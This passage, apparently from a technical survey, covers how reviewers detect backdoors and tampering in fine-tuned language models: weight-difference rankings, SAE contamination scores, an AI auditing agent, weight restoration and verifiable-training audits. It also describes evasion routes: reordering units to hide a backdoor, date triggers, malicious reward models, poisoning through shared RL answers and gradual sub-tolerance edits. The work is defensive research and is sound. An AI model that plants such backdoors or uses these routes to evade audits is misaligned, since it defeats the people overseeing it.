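| Obeys harmful requests (full training) | 11 → 15 | 7 → 4 | 1,540 → 1,353 |
| Obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 → 32 | 1 → 3 | 6,568 → 3,527 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 → 23 | 4 → 3 | 61 → 2,012 |
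| Criticizes Elon Musk | 31 → 12 | 20 → 1 | 2,209 → 2,864 |

Reading the weights with the refined lens put a revealing word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. ADL was far less precise, and it lost most of its remaining signal when the attacker trained the model to remove the trace. This attacker had an unusual advantage because, in most of the models, the penalty applied to the same words that the researchers used for scoring. Other words might still have revealed the backdoor.

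An attacker can also hide a change from the weight-based method. The researchers reordered the whale model's internal units, along with the matrices that feed them, which left its behaviour unchanged but filled ΔW with noise. The highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st place, even with the refined lens. In a second test, they trained only the matrices that read from the running total, and it fell to 261st because the method uses only the matrices that write to that total. ADL ranked the whale words as high after the reordering as before it, and higher in the second test. A reviewer with a trusted base checkpoint should at least notice the reordering, since it changes far more than an ordinary RL update.

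For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Most controls gave no false alarm. But for the LoRA model that obeyed harmful requests, words about refusing ranked just as high in the list from the control's weights. The lists showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. A related method for finding the trigger ranked it first or second in four of the six models, but also ranked it highly in their controls. The reviewer would have to test each candidate trigger to see whether it changes the model's behaviour.

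Between 20% and 50% of these models' training examples contained the backdoor, so a backdoor in a smaller share of the examples in a long training run would be harder to find. None of the models had RL training, and there was no legitimate reason for any of them to discuss whales. A benign RL update that teaches tool use would probably put words about tools at the top of the list, so the reviewer would learn what had changed but would still have to decide whether it was harmful.

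### A score from the features that changed

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, reduces the change in features to one number. The method trains an SAE on the base model and runs 10 to 30 prompts through both models. For each prompt it takes the difference between their activations at the last token, Δh, and calculates

score = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh)))‖²

Enc converts the difference into features, the mask removes those that mostly reflect writing style, and Dec converts the rest back into an activation. The reviewer compares the average score with the average for a fine-tune she knows is clean.

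In a model with half a billion parameters, the score separated clean fine-tunes from ones trained on harmful medical advice with an AUC of 1, even when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. A method that looked for harm in the model's answers found nothing until the share of harmful examples reached 7.5%. The score's AUC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when the attacker used a rank-4 LoRA adapter.

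The gap between clean and contaminated models barely grew when the share of harmful examples rose twentyfold, from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% to 3.67 at 20%. This is hard to explain, and it conflicts with Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share, which assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the harmful share. The score may level off at a very small harmful share, or it may partly reflect some other difference between the clean and contaminated runs.

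Parekh's paper doesn't report a benign RL control, so it's unclear how the score treats benign RL updates. Parekh used SFT to train the same small model on text with a legal persona and on random tokens, and neither raised the score above that of a clean fine-tune. The score perfectly detected 10% contamination in the one tested model that used RL from human feedback. But that model's outputs had also moved much further from the base than those of an SFT model, with a KL divergence of 4.65 compared with 0.10. A benign RL update that moved the outputs as far might get a high score too.

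Parekh also tested whether the features that had changed most caused the harm. Setting 16 of them to zero while a contaminated model was running cut its rate of harmful answers from 70% to 10%, without making its text less fluent. This is better evidence than the score alone, because it ties the changed features to a harmful behaviour. But Parekh doesn't report a control with 16 random features, or explain why this model, with 5% contamination, gave harmful answers 70% of the time when the earlier test found no harm in the answers at that level. The two tests may have used different prompts.

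### An agent that investigates

Somebody has to follow up on the ranked words and unusual conversations, and an AI agent can do part of that work. Neural Sentinel's most informative verdict came from examining the model's behaviour, and Egler and colleagues took this approach much further. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 the fine-tuning data, the models from before and after fine-tuning, and tools for querying both. The agent investigated for about 20 turns, then rated the risk from 0 to 10.

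The researchers ran over 1,400 audits of eight malicious fine-tunes and five benign ones, all made with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In one case, the training data included text in a cipher. The auditing agent worked out the cipher from a few examples and used it to send a harmful request. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher.

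| What the agent could use | Malicious audits caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and the standard requests | 35.6% |
| Training data, questions and requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| All tools, including data summaries and code | 56.2% |

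The agent did very badly when it could only question the models, because it needed the training data to find out which trigger or cipher to try. Our reviewer often has no training data, so she might give the agent the extreme conversations or ranked words from a weight analysis instead. Egler and colleagues suggest adding tools that compare the insides of the two models, but leave this to future work.

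The 1% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate because it comes from one wrong verdict in 100 audits of only five benign models. If the rate is accurate, about 36% of the flags would be correct in the hub with 10 tampered models in 1,000. Combining audits reduced false alarms considerably. When the agent had only the data and the ability to ask questions, it caught 5.6% of malicious audits without a false alarm. A lead agent that reviewed ten such audits before deciding caught 49.4%.

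Some of the false alarms reflected real weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very coherent. An audit of behaviour can therefore show that a model is unsafe without showing that anyone tampered with it.

### Restoring the suspect part

Suppose the reviewer has found a part of the model that changed unusually and wants to know what it does. She can put its base weights back, leave the rest of the updated model alone, and see which behaviours disappear. For each behaviour she calculates

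share removed = (rate in updated model − rate after restoring) ÷ (rate in updated model − rate in base model)

She also needs a comparison, since restoring any part of a model may disturb it. She can first restore a random part of the same kind with the same number of weights. But she picked the suspect part because it had changed a lot, so restoring a random part would probably have less effect simply because that part had changed less. In a second comparison, she should restore enough random parts to undo the same total change, measured by the energy of ΔW. If the suspect part has a larger effect than all of 19 random choices, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20.

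The table gives made-up results for a benign RL update that taught a model to use tools. The last row applies only to a second, malicious update, which gives the same results in the first three rows but also installs a backdoor.

| Behaviour | Base | Updated | Suspect part restored | Random parts restored, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a suitable tool when asked | 5% | 85% | 21% | 81% |
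| Solves maths problems | 60% | 62% | 61% | 62% |
| Sends private files to a stranger, no trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sends private files to a stranger, trigger present | 0% | 90% | 9% | 86% |

For the honest update, restoring the suspect part removes (85 − 21)/(85 − 5) = 80% of the gain in tool use, while restoring the random parts removes 5%. The maths score hardly changes, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the drop. The reviewer can conclude that the suspect part is largely responsible for tool use, and she has found no sign that it does anything harmful.

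For the malicious update, restoring the same part also removes 90% of the file theft, which would be strong evidence that the update is malicious. But she can fill in the last row only if she knows the trigger, and without that row the results for the two updates are identical.

To look for the trigger, she can run a large sample of real conversations through the updated model and the restored one, then read those where the two models' answers differ most. This comparison picks out the effects of the suspect part, whereas comparing with the base model would turn up every effect of the update. WeightWatch's flagged conversations and the ranked words would be good places to start.

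With full-parameter RL, restoring one matrix may have little effect because the update changes nearly all of them. She could restore half of the layers, then smaller groups, until she finds the smallest group whose restoration removes the behaviour. She can also add only the suspect part's ΔW to the base model. If the base model then starts calling tools, that part alone is enough to produce the behaviour.

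Researchers have already tried similar interventions on activations. Zhong and Raghunathan took the model trained to forget hazardous biology and removed the directions their monitor had flagged from its activations. This recovered 77% of the lost score on a biology test and barely affected general knowledge, though they had to loosen the monitor until it flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations. The same method failed on the Harry Potter model, which kept inventing facts about the books. Neither these experiments nor amplifying the single tool-use feature shows which weights produce a behaviour. A useful experiment would be to restore parts of the weights after an honest RL run and compare the effect with restoring random parts. This needs only the two checkpoints and a set of prompts.

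### What a clean result leaves open

If the reviewer tries 10,000 ordinary prompts and sees no harmful answers, she can be 95% confident that the true rate on prompts of that kind is below about 3 in 10,000. A service with a million conversations a day could still produce up to 300 harmful answers daily. The calculation also covers only prompts like the ones she sampled, and an attacker would choose a trigger that ordinary prompts don't contain.

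A restoration test can miss harm in other ways. If restoring the suspect part doesn't remove a harmful behaviour, that part may still contribute to it, because another part can produce the same behaviour on its own. Khilar's backdoor, for example, survived when he restored the weights in which it was visible. Even if the restoration removes the behaviour, the rest of the model may contain a second backdoor with a different trigger.

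Some triggers can't appear in a sample of past conversations. The trigger in *SilentCall* is the system date, so before the chosen year that agent would pass every test here unless the reviewer changed the date.

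## Checking that the declared training produced the update

Our reviewer can use records made during the run to check whether the publisher's account of the training is true, but only if the publisher started keeping them before training began. The reviewer can't verify that account from behavioural tests or ΔW.

### Hashes, signatures and recomputation

A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so if the reviewer's copy has the hash the publisher listed, nobody has altered the file since the publisher computed it. But an attacker who breaks into a model hub could replace both the file and the listed hash. The publisher can guard against this with a digital signature, signing the hash with a private key so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm who released the file.

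Neither a hash nor a signature shows how the weights were made. A publisher could train a model, edit one matrix by hand, and then hash and sign the result. To rule this out, somebody has to repeat the stated training and confirm that it produces these weights.

| What happened | Hash | Signature | Full recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the file after release | Fails | Fails | Fails |
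| Someone replaced the file and its listed hash | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The publisher edited the weights after training, then signed them | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The publisher ran the declared training with a harmful reward | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Repeating a whole run takes as much compute as the original, and the result may not match even if the publisher was honest. As *SciCheck* (2026) points out, two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end with different but equally valid models. Rerunning a few steps from a recorded state, on recorded data, should give nearly the same result every time. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) was an early scheme for logging a run so that someone else could recompute parts of it.

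### Auditing a run in blocks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a scheme for clients who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model. The client supplies the data and settings but may never see the weights. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before the two agree on a contract.

AFTUNE treats training as a grid of model layers by training steps and divides it into blocks of, for example, four layers by eight steps.

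1. During training, the provider saves the weights and the optimizer's state at the start and end of each block. At every step, it also saves the activations and gradients that pass between neighbouring groups of layers.
2. The provider sends the client hashes of everything it saved, which it may also sign.
3. After training, the client chooses which blocks to check.
4. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the provider can't tamper with, confirms that the saved values match their hashes and recomputes the block.
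5. The block passes if the recomputed values are close enough to the recorded ones.

The hashes are useful even though an untrusted provider computes them, because the provider commits to every saved value before the client chooses what to check. The chain of blocks starts from the published hash of the base model and the client's own data, and each block's outputs are the next block's inputs. If the provider cheated anywhere, at least one block's recorded outputs won't follow from its inputs.

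The reviewer must also confirm that the record ends with the file she received. If the publisher trained in float32 and released a bfloat16 copy, the hashes won't match unless the record includes the conversion, which she can repeat.

In tests on language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, recording increased training time by 11% to 36% and took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage per 2,048 training examples.

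Jin and colleagues then planted two backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B by editing its weights. One used BadEdit, and the other used Concept-ROT, whose backdoor responds to a whole topic (here, computer science) instead of a trigger word. Each edit changed four layers across two blocks. In both cases the altered blocks' outputs were far from the correct values, so a client who checked either block would have detected the edit.

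### The odds of checking an altered block

If a run has N blocks, the provider has altered k of them and the client checks s at random, the chance of catching the provider is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s blocks from n. If one of 100 blocks is altered and the client checks 10, the chance is 10%. If 20 are altered, it is about 90%, because the chance that all ten checked blocks are clean is 80/100 × 79/99 × … × 71/91, or 9.5%. To have a 90% chance of finding a single altered block, the client would have to check 90 of them.

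Jin and colleagues used the same formula to calculate detection probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps, so the training divides into 128 blocks, each covering four layers for eight steps. The probabilities in the table are for a provider that confines its cheating to as few blocks as possible.

| What the provider does | Blocks altered | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
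|---|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 64 | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 32 | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 2 | 20% | 35.9% |
| Changes 20% of the weights | 2 | 30% | 51.4% |
| Changes 10% of the weights | 1 | 50% | 50.0% |

A client worried about a particular attack can choose which blocks to check accordingly. Replaced training examples enter through the first group of layers, which covers only 16 of the 128 blocks. Jin and colleagues report that checking 10% of blocks, all from this group, would catch the 10% replacement 97.8% of the time. They seem to mean 10% of all 128 blocks, or about 13 of the 16, because checking 10% of the 16 would cover only two blocks and catch the replacement about a quarter of the time.

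An edit to one matrix fits inside a single block, so random checks are especially likely to miss it. But a reviewer who can compute ΔW can use it to choose which blocks to check. If the unusual change lies within one group of four layers, she can request the 16 blocks that cover those layers throughout training. This takes an eighth of the work of a full audit and would expose any change written directly into those weights. Sixteen random blocks would include the altered one only 12.5% of the time. She should also check the neighbouring blocks, because a provider could produce the same change by recording false gradients at the edge of the group.

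Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, add a check that can catch small edits without replaying the step. At each step, the trainer multiplies every weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and records the result, called a "sketch". The sketch at the end of one step must match the sketch at the start of the next, so an edit made between steps causes a mismatch unless it leaves the sketch unchanged.

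For example, suppose the sketch of a row with two weights is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Changing only one weight always changes the sketch, so an attacker has to change both to hide an edit, perhaps by adding 0.8 to the first and subtracting 0.6 from the second. In a large matrix, a hidden edit has to change many weights. This guarantee therefore covers sparse edits but not ROME's, which change nearly every entry in a matrix. An ordinary ROME edit would probably still change the sketch, but an attacker might be able to design one that didn't. The auditor would then have to find it by replaying randomly chosen steps.

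In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) used the provider's own reports of how much the loss and weights had changed to try to choose better steps to check. The most unusual 15% of steps included 9 of the 15 where they had quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped the update. Compared with random checks designed to have the same chance of selecting an altered step, this method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests but increased it by 38% for skipped updates. They used their knowledge of the altered steps to decide how many checks to make, which a real auditor couldn't do.

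### Tolerance or an exact match

Jin and colleagues argue that most of AFTUNE's checks can't flag an honest provider. If the provider replaces the client's data, the hash won't match, and a substituted model will usually have matrices of the wrong shape. Detecting altered weights requires more judgement, because different processors round numbers differently.

To see whether a tolerance for rounding would let attacks through, the researchers searched for the smallest weight changes that would plant a backdoor or make the model answer one chosen input wrongly. The changes they found were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors, so a threshold should fit between the two. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't measure a false-alarm rate over many honest runs.

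The margin may be smaller for RL. The tolerance is relative to the size of the weights, and RL typically moves them very little. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.02 would move by at most about 0.000008 in eight steps, or 0.04% of its value. If the tolerance were looser than that, a provider could change the weights by more than honest training would and still pass the check.

Xia and colleagues warn that a tolerance also lets an attacker build up a change gradually, with each step small enough to pass. They cite *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), a critique of the earlier scheme. Their own system requires every bit to match. On the same type of processor, with software that fixes the order of the arithmetic, they replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and reproduced all of them exactly. These settings and the recording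 slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%.

For an exact replay, the provider has to save the weights, the optimizer's state, the position in the learning-rate schedule and in the data, and the state of the random-number generator. In one test, Xia and colleagues planted three faults in a 100-step run and chose ten steps at random to check. At one of these steps, the provider had reported no change in the weights, but the replay gave a change of 0.085, so the audit rejected the run.

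A provider can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that it did the computation, without revealing the weights or private data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies these proofs to training. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusted hardware, but they are still very slow. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 extra minutes to prove how a 13-billion-parameter model produced a single token.

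### Replaying an RL run

A client can hash supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data in advance, but in RL the prompts may be the only data that exist before the run, as *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes. An auditor therefore has to check the weight update and also confirm that the declared model wrote each answer and that the declared scoring rule produced each recorded score.

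For this, the publisher has to log:

- the prompts, in order, and which version of the model answered each one
- every token of every answer, with the probability the model gave it
- the random seeds and sampling settings
- the scoring code or reward model, and every score
- the responses of any tools or outside services
- the software versions and types of processor.

Fixing the random seeds isn't enough to reproduce an RL run that relies on remote models or live services. *TRACER* (2026) fixed the seeds in its own runs, but this couldn't make those systems give the same responses again. An auditor can replay the run with the logged responses but has to trust that they are genuine.

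Generating the same answers again is also difficult, because the way a server rounds its calculations can depend on how many requests it is processing at once. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer may then change too, so a numerical tolerance doesn't help. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that removes this dependence and, with a project called slime, used it to make RL training fully reproducible.

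RL systems also commonly generate answers with one program and train on them with another, and the two can give the same word slightly different probabilities. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) introduced a way to make them agree exactly. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does the same while adding only 3% to the time to generate each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes similar software for a large developer's training and inference. These tools were mainly built to make training more stable or easier to debug, but an auditor could also use them to replay a run.

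Researchers have tested verification on parts of RL. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), untrusted computers generated answers for a real RL run. Each computer sent a compact record of its computations, which a verifier could check up to 100 times faster than generating the answers. In its developers' tests, the method, *TOPLOC* (2025), detected every unauthorized change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. These checks cover the answers, not the weight updates that follow. Templar Research's *grail-v0*, another decentralized RL system, also has a verification process, and its developers describe the whole training loop as public and verifiable.

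*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a score came from a particular reward model without revealing the model. Each proof took 50 to 206 seconds to generate. At 50 seconds each, proving all 320,000 scores in the RL experiment described earlier would take about 185 days on one machine, so an auditor would have to rely on a sample.

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, replayed the recorded actions of small networks trained with RL to balance a pole or swing a jointed arm. The replay confirmed the record of what the networks did, but Liu notes that it can't recover the weights or gradients during training, or show that whoever made the record was honest.

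The three schemes that recompute weight updates come from Jin's team, Xia's team, and Liu and Sharma. All three groups tested their schemes on supervised fine-tuning or ordinary language-model training, not RL. A useful next test would be to record a reproducible RL run, secretly edit one weight matrix partway through, and see whether an auditor with the log could find the edit.

### A faithful run with a malicious reward

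A publisher could declare a GRPO run with a particular reward model, record every step honestly, and still produce a model with a backdoor. This could happen if the reward model favours harmful answers whenever a prompt contains a secret word. The run would pass a complete audit because the answers and scores are genuine and each weight update replays exactly.

Liao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that a reward model is well trained, unbiased or aligned. Xia and colleagues also acknowledge it, and treat harmful data that the client and provider have agreed to use as out of scope. A backdoor already present in the base checkpoint would also pass the audit, because the audit starts from that checkpoint.

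Poisoned data can also come from other participants in the training run. *Hail to the Thief*, by Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, studied GRPO runs in which several computers share the answers they generate, and found that malicious participants could poison the others' models through those answers. Recomputing the weight updates wouldn't reveal the attack, because the updates follow correctly from the poisoned answers. The auditor would also have to check that the declared model generated the answers.

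A complete audit rules out an edit after training and shows the reviewer which reward the publisher used. She could spot an openly harmful reward like Cao's by reading the grader's instructions. A reward model trained on poisoned human feedback is harder to judge, because she would have to test it without knowing the secret word.
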